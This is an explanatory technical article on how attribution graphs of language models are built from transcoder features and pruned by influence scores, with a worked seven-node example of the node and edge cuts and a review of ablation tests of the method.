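# Pruning attribution graphs to a readable subgraph

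## What an attribution graph contains and why it has to be cut down

An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output of a language model on one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, the internal components that are active on it and the most likely next words. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributed directly to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains neural networks through their internal parts, use these graphs to form hypotheses about how a model produced an answer. One such hypothesis is that a model activates something that represents Texas before completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A complete graph is too large for anyone to read, so researchers prune it by scoring its nodes and edges and deleting those with low scores. The conclusions they can then draw about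 the model depend on which nodes and edges remain.

### Features and transcoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP uses many artificial neurons to transform the information at a single position. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. After the last layer, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

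Neurons look like the natural nodes for a graph of this process. The trouble is that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and that neurons are seldom at zero, so it is hard to tell which ones matter on a given token. Graphs made of neurons do exist, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) presents some. Most work on attribution graphs, however, starts from a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with few units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the basic form, where $x$ is the MLP's input and $\hat{y}$ the reconstructed output:

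$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training pushes most of the others to zero too. A feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines how strongly it activates on a given input. The feature then adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, to the output in proportion to its activation. The transcoders in that study had 32 times as many features as the model's vectors had dimensions, which leaves room for each feature to specialise. One feature in the small language model GPT-2, for example, responded most to "owsky", "zyk", "kowski" and other fragments of mostly Polish surnames. The researchers also inspected 50 random features from a transcoder for a 410-million-parameter model, mixed with features from a rival method, without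 knowing which method each came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the 50 transcoder features and a possible one in 8.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) serves a single layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set out the pruning method in use today, mainly uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes its input at one layer and adds to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and all later ones. A single CLT feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical PLT features that amplify the same information from layer to layer, which shortens the paths in the graph. The largest CLTs in the paper had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

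### A replacement model for one prompt

Putting transcoder features in place of the MLPs yields a replacement model. On its own it is a mediocre stand-in. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (The test was a fairly hard one, since it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

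Explaining a particular output requires a closer match than that, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for the prompt being studied. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. At each layer and token position, they add back the reconstruction error, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. They also freeze the recorded attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws from each of the others) and the recorded denominators that the model uses to normalise its vectors. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt, but not on others, because the error terms are specific to this prompt.

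Freezing removes every nonlinearity except the one inside each feature, which makes well-defined edge weights possible. It also means that the graph shows what information attention carried from one position to another, but not why attention went there. The error terms are not negligible either, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest 18-layer CLT and 21.7% for the largest Haiku one. Because two models can produce the same output through different computations, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model.

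### Nodes and edges

The graph of the local replacement model has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One token of the prompt | Outgoing only |
| Feature | One feature active at one token position | Incoming and outgoing |
| Error | The reconstruction error at one layer and one position | Outgoing only |
| Logit | One candidate for the next token | Incoming only |

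A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes, and the graph omits inactive features. For the logit nodes, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten.

An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

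Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is a linear weight, the amount by which the target's input changes per unit of the source's activation. For two PLT features at the same position with no attention in between, this weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, as Dunefsky and colleagues showed. In general, a contribution can travel by many routes, either directly along the residual stream or through one or more attention heads, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all of them. It excludes routes through other features, which appear in the graph as paths of several edges. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so the embedding or error vector replaces the product of activation and decoder vector.

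Because everything between source and target is linear, the contributions add up. A feature's preactivation, its value before the nonlinearity, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose one source has activation 4 and linear weight 0.5, so it contributes +2.0. A second source has activation 3 and weight −0.2, so it contributes −0.6, and an error node contributes +0.3. The target feature's preactivation is then 1.7, and the feature is active if 1.7 is above its threshold. If the transcoder has bias terms, as in the formula above, they add a constant. These terms add up exactly to the preactivation, so for any active feature the graph contains a complete list of what drove it.

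### How large the raw graph gets

In the largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, an average of 88 features per token were active in the 18-layer model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A 20-token prompt would therefore give about 1,760 feature nodes in the 18-layer model. Adding 20 embeddings, 340 error nodes (the CLT covers 17 layers, since the model's first layer has no MLP) and up to ten logits brings the total to roughly 2,100 nodes. In Haiku, the same prompt would give about 4,700 feature nodes alone.

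The number of edges is a larger problem than the number of nodes. All features share the residual stream, so almost every feature has some weight, however tiny, on almost every feature in a later layer at the same or a later position. If the active features are spread evenly over layers and positions, about a quarter of all ordered pairs can have an edge. That gives about 950,000 edges for the 18-layer model on 20 tokens, and five to six million among the features of Haiku. This estimate is crude, but it agrees with Ameisen and colleagues, who say that graphs can have millions of edges even on short prompts. Doubling the prompt length roughly doubles the number of nodes and quadruples the number of edges.

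Large graphs are hard to compute as well as to read. Each target node needs its own backward pass through the model, and Hanna and colleagues warn that the table of edge weights becomes prohibitively large on long inputs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore compute incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential features of each prompt. With that limit, a graph takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a study of a newer CLT design, uses a budget of 360 active features per token, so a prompt of 21 tokens would exceed 7,500. On longer prompts, some selection therefore happens before pruning begins.

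### What a reader hopes to find

In the standard illustration, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG", which is a single token in its vocabulary, so one graph covers the whole completion. Because the organisation is fictional, the model cannot simply have memorised its acronym.

After pruning and some manual work, three main paths remain prominent, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which raise the logit. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, also promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly through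 the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

The boxes in their diagram are supernodes, groups of features with a similar role. For instance, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. They then checked the diagram by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA".

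Pruning should make it possible to reduce a graph with perhaps hundreds of thousands of edges to a dozen or so labelled boxes. It can work only if a small part of the graph carries most of the effect on the output, which Ameisen and colleagues report is typically the case.

### From the raw graph to the pruned one

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through transcoders one prompt at a time, using a greedy search. The search started from one feature, worked backwards, kept only the strongest contributors at each step and merged the surviving paths into a graph. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues computed attributions in much the same way but described their pruning as "more global", because it ranks each node by its influence, the node's total effect on the output over all paths. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models with public weights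 in May 2025. Some later graphs, hosted on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, add a node type for attention.

At the default settings, pruning typically leaves about one node in 10 and one edge in 500, though the exact figures depend on prompt length. The share of edges left is smaller partly because removing a node also removes every edge connected to it. If edges were spread evenly, removing 90% of the nodes would remove 99% of the edges, and a separate cut would then keep one in five of the rest. For the 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model, pruning leaves about 210 nodes and 1,900 edges.

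These ratios do not hold for every kind of graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image-generation model, merges nodes across positions before pruning. Pruning then reduced the number of nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10.

Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too much to interpret at once, and they built an interactive viewer for exploring it piece by piece. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, pruned somewhat harder than the default on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and still had around 585 features per graph. They note that annotating one graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, assume that human comprehension deteriorates at around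 400 features, though they did not test this on readers.

Finished diagrams are much smaller. Patel and colleagues counted an average of about 34 features, grouped into six or seven supernodes, in 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. Annotators choose these features from the pruned graph, so a feature that the algorithm has deleted cannot appear in the diagram.

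## How each node's influence on the output is computed

A node can strongly affect the output without having a strong direct edge to it. In the acronym graph, the features for "Analytics" raise the "DAG" logit mostly through later features, so ranking nodes by their direct edges to the logit would place these features too low. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a score called influence, which includes every path from a node to the output, whatever its length. The calculation needs only the edge weights and some matrix algebra, and can be followed by hand on a seven-node graph.

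### Turning edge weights into shares

The example graph has two token embeddings (E1 and E2), three features (F1, F2 and F3), one error node (R) and one logit (L) with probability 1. It has nine edges:

| Target | Raw weights of incoming edges | Sum of absolute weights | Share of each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | E1: 3, E2: 1 | 4 | E1: 0.75, E2: 0.25 |
| F2 | E2: 2, R: 2 | 4 | E2: 0.50, R: 0.50 |
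| F3 | F1: 4, F2: −1 | 5 | F1: 0.80, F2: 0.20 |
| L | F3: 6, F2: 2, R: 2 | 10 | F3: 0.60, F2: 0.20, R: 0.20 |

The calculation first takes the absolute value of each edge weight, so the weight of −1 from F2 to F3 becomes 1. Ameisen and colleagues do this in their pseudocode, as does *DifFRACT* for its image model, and the figures below do the same. Influence therefore has no sign, so a node that suppresses the output can score as high as one that promotes it, and edges that cancel each other out in the model both add to the score. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead. That would delete the edge from F2 to F3 and attribute all of F3's input to F1, raising F1's final influence from 0.48 to 0.60 and lowering F2's from 0.32 to 0.20, which would move F2 from fifth place to last.

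The next step divides each node's incoming weights by their sum, which gives the shares in the last column. Multiplying raw weights along a path would be misleading. The path E1→F1→F3→L would have a strength of 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 and the direct edge R→L only 2, largely because the first product has more factors. With shares, E1 supplies 75% of F1's input, F1 supplies 80% of F3's and F3 supplies 60% of L's. The path's strength is then 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.36, compared with 0.20 for R→L. If all weights were positive and no feature had a bias, the strength of a path from an embedding or error node would be exactly the fraction of the logit's input that arrived along it. This equality fails when some weights are negative, and influence is then a measure of importance rather than a literal breakdown of the logit.

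The shares form a matrix $A$, with one row per target and one column per source:

$$A[t,s] = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

Here $A_{s \to t}$ is the raw edge weight. Each row sums to 1, except that embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros. (*DifFRACT* puts sources in the rows and targets in the columns, and so normalises columns. The scores come out the same.)

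### Adding up the paths

$A$ holds the strengths of paths with a single edge. For paths with two edges, one multiplies the two shares and adds up the products over every possible node in the middle. As Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, spell out in their work on editing facts stored in language models, this is the rule for multiplying a matrix by itself, so the two-edge paths are in $A^2$, the three-edge paths in $A^3$, and so on. The total over all lengths is

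$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry $B[t,s]$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$ over all paths. With a single logit, the influence scores are simply the logit's row of $B$:

| Node | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| E1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
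| R | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| F2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.32 |
| E2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.40 |

F1 has no edge to the logit but ranks second because it supplies most of the input to F3. R reaches the logit directly, through F2 alone, and through F2 and then F3.

This infinite sum has a finite value because all its terms after the first few are zero. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no cycles. Listing the nodes in order of layer therefore puts all the nonzero entries of $A$ on one side of the diagonal. Such a matrix is nilpotent, meaning that its powers are all zero from some point on. In the example, no path has more than three edges, so $A^4 = 0$. In the 18-layer model, whose CLT covers 17 layers, the longest possible path runs from an embedding through one feature per layer to a logit and has 18 edges. *One Nonlinearity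 Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a toy scale, confirmed this for a graph with 8 layers and 306 active nodes, where the eighth power was exactly zero.

The formula with the inverse follows directly. If $n$ is the length of the longest path, then

$$(I + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^n)(I - A) = I - A^{n+1} = I$$

so the sum in the first bracket is the inverse of $I - A$, and subtracting $I$ leaves $B$. The result is exact, with no approximation from cutting the series short. Liu and colleagues also prove the formula for matrices in general, on the condition that the norm of $A$ (a measure of its size) is below 1. A matrix of shares fails that condition under the norm that takes the largest row sum, which here is exactly 1, but a nilpotent matrix does not need it. In practice they skip the inverse and build $B$ up by repeated multiplication.

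Most prompts have several candidates for the next token. The score is then an average of the logits' rows of $B$, weighted by their probabilities $p_l$:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \frac{\sum_l p_l \, B[l,s]}{\sum_l p_l}$$

If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a feature has an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.2 on the second, the feature's score is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.4. The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the logit weights on the wrong side for this indexing, which would give every node a score of zero, but it is clear from the text that the row average is meant.

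Averaging over candidates can give a high score to a feature that raises two candidates' logits equally, even though that feature does not affect the choice between them. To study that choice, users of the *circuit-tracer* library by Hanna and colleagues can start from the difference between the two logits instead.

### Scores in a partly built graph

The formula assumes that all the edges are known. On long prompts, the programme computes incoming edges only for the most influential features, so it has to find those features before it has the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues first compute the edges into the logits. They then score the nodes found so far, compute the edges into the highest-scoring ones, and repeat the last two steps until they reach a set number of nodes.

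In the example, the first round gives F3 a score of 0.60 and F2 and R 0.20 each. Processing F3 next reveals F1, with a score of 0.48, and raises F2 to 0.32. Processing F1 then gives E1 its full score of 0.36 and E2 an initial 0.12. If the budget ran out before F2 was processed, E2 would stay at 0.12 instead of reaching 0.28, and R would stay at 0.20 instead of reaching 0.36. Scores in a partial graph are always lower bounds, because the shares already computed are correct and only the contributions of some paths are missing. The shortfall is largest for nodes that act through many weak intermediaries, none of which scores high enough to be processed.

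*DifFRACT* built graphs for 30 target features with 500 and with 1,500 backward passes, and compared the predicted influence between features with the effects of ablation in the original image model. Tripling the number of backward passes raised the rank correlation between the two only from 0.658 to 0.691, while the pruned graphs grew from 317 nodes to 652.

### Why the scores add up to more than the output

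A node's influence can also be read as the probability that a random walk backwards from L visits it. The walk chooses each step with the shares as probabilities. It goes from L to F3 with probability 0.60, from F3 to F1 with probability 0.80, and so on, until it reaches a node without inputs. Every walk ends at exactly one of E1, E2 and R, so these three scores (0.36, 0.28 and 0.36) sum to 1. The walk also visits features on its way, and their scores bring the total for all six nodes to 2.40, although there is only one logit to explain.

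The total therefore counts each path once for every node on it except the logit. The path E1→F1→F3→L has a strength of 0.36 and adds 0.36 to each of three nodes, or 1.08 in all. The path R→L has a strength of 0.20 and adds 0.20 to one node. Across the whole graph, the combined strength is 0.20 for paths with one edge, 0.20 for paths with two edges, and 0.60 for paths with three edges. The total is 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.40, which is the average path length weighted by strength.

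Dunefsky and colleagues merged the paths in their earlier transcoder circuits specifically to prevent double counting. In their graphs, a node's attribution is the sum over all distinct paths that begin at it, so a path found several times during the search counts only once for that node. Influence also counts each path only once per node. The double counting described here arises later, when the pruning method adds up the scores of different nodes to determine how many to keep.

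The default node threshold keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 80% of the total, which in the example is 80% of 2.40, or 1.92. This is not the same as 80% of the logit. Ameisen and colleagues say in their appendix that the thresholds correspond to a percentage of logit influence "very roughly speaking". Their main text says that the default setting reduces "the behavior explained" by only 20%, but the definition does not support that claim. Hanna and Ameisen define the threshold more exactly in their later study, as the smallest number of top nodes whose influence sums to 80% of the total.

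The effect of the 80% cutoff also depends on how long the paths are. Suppose F3 were a chain of three near-identical features in successive layers, each the only input to the next, as often happens with per-layer transcoders. Each would have an influence of 0.60, so the total would rise from 2.40 to 3.60, and the chain would account for half of it, compared with a quarter for F3 alone. E1 would still have a score of 0.36, but its share of the total would fall from 15% to 10%. A cut at a fixed percentage could therefore keep a different set of nodes, even though the order of the other nodes and the way the prompt produces the output would be the same.

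This matters when comparing graphs from different kinds of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs. Their measure counts only paths that start at embeddings (in the example it would be 2.84, not 2.40), so it is not quite the sum of the scores. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the same threshold is not an equivalent criterion for both kinds of graph.

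### Testing influence against ablation

Influence is computed from the graph, so a high score is useful only if the node also matters in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. They then correlated the logarithm of this effect with the logarithm of three possible predictors: the feature's influence, its direct edge to the logit and its activation. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. This supports the main design choice behind the influence score, which is to count longer paths to the logit as well as the direct edge.

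In a second test, the researchers measured the relative change in every later feature's activation when they ablated a feature, and compared it with the ablated feature's influence on that later feature. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a high influence but no effect, or a low influence but a large effect.

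These are good results for a score that ignores signs and requires only one matrix inversion, but the tests favor the method somewhat. They hold the attention patterns at their original values, as the graph does, so they cannot detect a feature that matters because it redirects attention. They also use constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers to values computed in advance and lets the model respond only after that range. For the pairs, the range ran from the ablated feature's own layer to two layers later. Ameisen and colleagues point out that under these conditions the direct effect of one feature on another is "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, since both come from the same fixed linear weights. Indirect effects, in which A changes B and B then changes C, are the real test of the graph's predictions. The correlation of 0.72 pools direct and indirect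 effects, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could well be lower.

*DifFRACT* ran a similar test under stricter conditions, subtracting a single feature in the original image model and letting everything else respond, including attention. Over 86 graphs, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for targets in the part of the model that processes the image and 0.55 for those in the part that processes the text. Single graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. On two other image models, the means were 0.62 and 0.58. Influence therefore still predicts the order of effects when attention is not frozen, but the correlation varies so much between graphs that the average is a poor guide to any one prompt.

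### Low-ranked features and joint ablations

Pruning uses influence to decide where to stop keeping nodes, and a correlation over all features is weak evidence of how well influence works for that decision. Influence varies over several orders of magnitude, so a score can have a high correlation because it separates the very important features from the negligible ones, even if it orders the ones in between poorly. *DifFRACT* found this pattern. Among pairs with low or middling influence, two with similar scores could differ in real effect by a factor of ten or more. Its test also covered only the 30 top-ranked features of each graph, out of thousands of nodes, so it provides no evidence about the features that pruning would usually discard.

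Ameisen and colleagues ablated the low-ranked features, but they report a single average for features of every rank. Pruning removes so many features that even a small error rate could matter. On the 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model, it removes roughly 1,600. If just 1% of those had a large effect, the pruned graph would lack 16 important features, about half the number in a finished hand-made diagram. Nobody has published the actual rate. One could measure it by ablating a random sample of the removed features and counting how many noticeably change the output.

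The other gap is that all of these tests remove one feature at a time, whereas pruning discards about nine in ten at once. The effects of removing features do not add up, because features have thresholds. For example, a feature with a threshold of 3 and ten inputs of 0.5 each has a preactivation of 5. Removing any one input lowers it to 4.5, a loss of 10%, but removing five lowers it to 2.5, which switches the feature off, a loss of 100%. In the toy model of *One Nonlinearity Left*, suppressing a single early feature pushed about 20 of the 96 features in each layer across their thresholds, and the graph's predictions became worse with every further layer. A toy model with artificial weights cannot show how often this happens in a language model, but it does show that suppressing one feature can be enough to cause it.

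Two studies of real models suggest that combinations matter there too. Chen and colleagues chose small sets of CLT features, scoring each set as a whole. When they took interactions between features into account, 50 features reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as 75 chosen without regard to interactions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined graphs made from a related type of network, which rebuilds a model's activations from a fixed number of top-scoring features. An intervention there changes which features are in the top group, and predictions improved greatly when the researchers repeated the selection afterwards. When they ablated many features at once, the most accurate method was integrated gradients, which follows the change in small steps, with the selection repeated. It was more accurate than the graph itself. In a separate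 patching test, however, the more accurate feature values gave less accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. Better predictions of what happens inside the graph may therefore not be enough to choose the right features to keep.

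## The two cuts, first nodes and then edges

The standard algorithm uses the influence scores to make two cuts. The first deletes nodes with little influence, together with every edge attached to them. The second deletes weak edges between the nodes that remain. Ameisen and colleagues published pseudocode for both, and Hanna and colleagues built them into *circuit-tracer*, where the user sets a node threshold (0.8 by default) and an edge threshold (0.98). The steps are:

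1. Compute the influence of every node on the output logits.
2. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they account for the node threshold's share of the total.
3. Delete the other nodes, then recompute all shares and influence scores on the smaller graph.
4. Score each remaining edge by multiplying the source's share of the target's input by the target's influence.
5. Sort the edges by score and keep them from the top down until they account for the edge threshold's share of the total.

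### The node cut

In the seven-node example, the influence scores add up to 2.40. Sorted from high to low, they give these running totals:

| Node | Influence | Cumulative share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.60 | 25.0% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 45.0% |
| E1 | 0.36 | 60.0% |
| R | 0.36 | 75.0% |
| F2 | 0.32 | 88.3% |
| E2 | 0.28 | 100.0% |

The top four nodes account for less than 80% of the influence and the top five for more, so whether F2 is kept depends on how the rule treats the node that crosses the threshold. The pseudocode keeps nodes whose cumulative share is at most the threshold, which drops F2. Hanna and Ameisen, who used *circuit-tracer*, describe the rule as keeping the smallest number of top nodes that reaches the threshold, which keeps F2. According to the library's documentation, the kept nodes' cumulative influence must likewise be at least the threshold.

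Unless several nodes have the same score, the two rules differ by at most one node. That hardly matters in a graph that keeps 200 nodes, but it can matter in a small graph or one with a dominant node. At a threshold of 0.2, the pseudocode would keep no nodes in the example, because F3 alone has 25%. The pseudocode's edge cut, unlike its node cut, keeps the edge that crosses the threshold.

The logit L is missing from the table because the formula gives it a score of zero. It has no outgoing edges and so no influence on anything. Both rules would therefore delete the one node that the graph is supposed to explain. Logits have to be exempt from the node cut, although the pseudocode has no line for this. (In the edge cut, it does correct for the problem by setting each logit's influence to its probability.)

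*circuit-tracer* stops adding logits when they cover 95% of the probability or when there are ten of them, so their number depends on how concentrated the probability is. If one token has a probability of 96%, the graph has a single logit node. If the ten most likely tokens have 4% each, it has ten, which cover only 40% of the probability. Hanna and Ameisen report that the 95% criterion is usually the one that applies. They also measure each logit relative to the average over the whole vocabulary, so a feature that raises every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, receives no attribution.

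The example also exempts the token embeddings, so E2 stays despite having the lowest score. This adds few nodes (at most 20 on a 20-token prompt, compared with about 210 in the pruned graph of the 18-layer model) and lets the reader see which words have little or no visible effect. The table counts exempt nodes towards the total, but a ranking could also leave them out. If it covered only F1, F2, F3 and R, the total would be 1.76, and F3, F1 and R would together reach 81.8% of it. Both rules would then drop F2, and the pseudocode's rule would also drop R. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't fully specify a node cut, even when two researchers compute influence the same way.

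### The edge cut

Suppose the node cut follows the pseudocode and drops F2. Its four edges go with it, leaving five of the original nine. The remaining inputs of each node must again add up to 1, so F3's share of L rises from 0.60 to 0.75, R's share of L rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and F1 becomes the only input of F3. The new influence scores are 0.75 for F3 and F1, 0.5625 for E1, 0.25 for R and 0.1875 for E2. The score of an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

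$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A[t,s] \times \text{influence}(t)$$

where $A[t,s]$ is the recomputed share and the logit has an influence of 1:

| Edge | Share of the target's input | Influence of the target | Edge score | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3→L | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 30.0% |
| F1→F3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 60.0% |
| E1→F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 82.5% |
| R→L | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 92.5% |
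| E2→F1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 100.0% |

All five edges stay at the default threshold of 0.98 and at 0.95, the value in Hanna and colleagues' example code. At 0.90, the first four edges are enough to reach the threshold, so E2→F1 is removed.

An edge's score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit uses that edge. An edge can therefore supply a large share of a feature's input and still have a low score. An edge that supplies 90% of the input to a feature with an influence of 0.01 scores 0.009, while an edge that supplies 5% of the logit's input scores 0.05. It also follows that the scores of all edges into a feature add up to that feature's influence, as do the scores of all edges out of it. For F1, the incoming total is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75, and the outgoing total is also 0.75.

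The two thresholds apply to different totals. In the example, the total score rises from 2.40 to 2.50 after the node cut, because removing F2 eliminates some of the shorter paths and so makes the average path longer. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.98 therefore doesn't show that the pruned graph accounts for 78% of the output.

Recomputing the shares can also promote weak edges. If a feature has 100 equal inputs and only two survive the node cut, each survivor's share rises from 1% to 50%. If the feature's own influence stays the same, the scores of its two remaining edges increase fiftyfold. Those edges may then survive the edge cut, even though 98% of the feature's input in the model came from nodes that were deleted. It is therefore worth checking an edge's raw weight before reading much into its presence. The sign of the raw weight also shows whether the edge excites or suppresses its target. The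 score has no sign, and the pseudocode returns a graph with only unsigned shares.

Even at a threshold of 0.98, the edge cut keeps only very roughly one in five of the edges that survive the node cut on the 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model. If this estimate is right, the weakest four-fifths of those edges account for only 2% of the total score.

### Nodes left without edges

The edge cut can leave nodes that survived the node cut with no edges. At an edge threshold of 0.90, E2 loses its edge to F1. Its only other edge was already removed along with F2, so E2 now has no connections. This is harmless for an embedding, since a reader can take it to mean that the word has no visible effect.

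Pruning can leave a feature with no outgoing edges or no incoming ones. A feature with no outgoing edges no longer contributes to anything in the graph, so deleting it loses nothing more. Deleting it may leave the features that fed into it without outgoing edges too, so the clean-up has to continue until no such feature remains. A feature with outgoing edges but no incoming ones is harder to handle, because deleting it hides a contributor to the output, while keeping it leaves a node whose activation is unexplained, much like an error node.

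The scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to its influence. At a threshold of 0.98, the deleted edges hold at most 2% of the total score, so a node with more than 2% of the total influence always keeps at least one outgoing edge. The same reasoning applies to a feature's incoming edges. But in a graph with 210 nodes, the average node's share of the influence is below 0.5%, so most nodes have no such guarantee.

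*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes a different kind of graph, in which each node is one token position at one layer. It first cuts edges, then keeps only the part of the graph still connected to the target, which is the difference between two logits at the last token. This removes every node that can no longer reach the output, but a node that still reaches the output and has lost its inputs would stay. The documented options for *circuit-tracer* cover the thresholds, the number of logits and the number of features, but not stranded nodes. Two tools could therefore apply the same thresholds and still report different node counts.

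### Pruning while building the graph

Both cuts require the complete graph, which is often impractical to build for long prompts. At 235 active features per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 feature nodes. A full table of the weights between them would have 55 billion entries and take up about 220 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing it would also require 235,000 backward passes, nearly all of them for features that the node cut would delete.

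For such prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph greedily, exploring the most influential nodes first and stopping at a set number. They treat features they have found but not explored as errors, since the graph shows what these features contribute but not what caused them. The limit of 7,500 features in the study by Hanna and Ameisen is also the default in *circuit-tracer*. A table with a row and a column for each of 7,500 features has 56 million entries and takes up about 225 megabytes. The library runs 256 backward passes at a time by default, so computing the table takes about 30 batches.

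The limit acts as an additional cut before the other two, and it affects how much influence the graph attributes to error. In the example, if the budget runs out after F3 and F1, F2 becomes an error node with an influence of 0.32. R now has 0.20, so error nodes account for 0.52 of the logit, compared with 0.36 in the full graph. The difference of 0.16 is the part of F2's influence that comes from E2, as a larger budget would have shown.

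*DifFRACT* keeps the two kinds of error separate. Its graphs explain one feature of an image-generation model instead of an output token. The program has a budget of 1,000 backward passes and processes 50 features at a time, but a graph still typically takes 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, including validation. When the budget runs out, the program merges the unexplored features at each layer and position into a "truncation error" node, separate from the node for the transcoder's reconstruction error. The merged node preserves nearly all of the features' combined contribution but no longer shows which features contributed. Keeping the errors separate also makes a poor graph easier to diagnose. If truncation errors dominate, the budget was too small. A larger budget will not help if reconstruction errors dominate, because those come from the transcoder.

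### Cutting edges first

In their work on editing facts, Liu and colleagues cut edges first and then nodes. For each node, they rank its sources by their total influence on it over all paths and keep the top sources up to a threshold. They then remove every node that no longer contributes to another.

The example shows how this works at a threshold of 0.7, using shares from the original graph instead of raw attribution scores. L has three sources, F3 (0.60), R (0.36) and F2 (0.32). F3 and R make up 75% of the sum, so F2's edge to L is cut. F1 supplies 80% of F3's input, so F2's edge to F3 is also cut. E1 supplies 75% of F1's input, so E2's edge to F1 is cut. F2 now has no outgoing edges and is removed. This leaves E2 with no outgoing edges, so it is removed too. The chain E1→F1→F3→L and the edge R→L remain.

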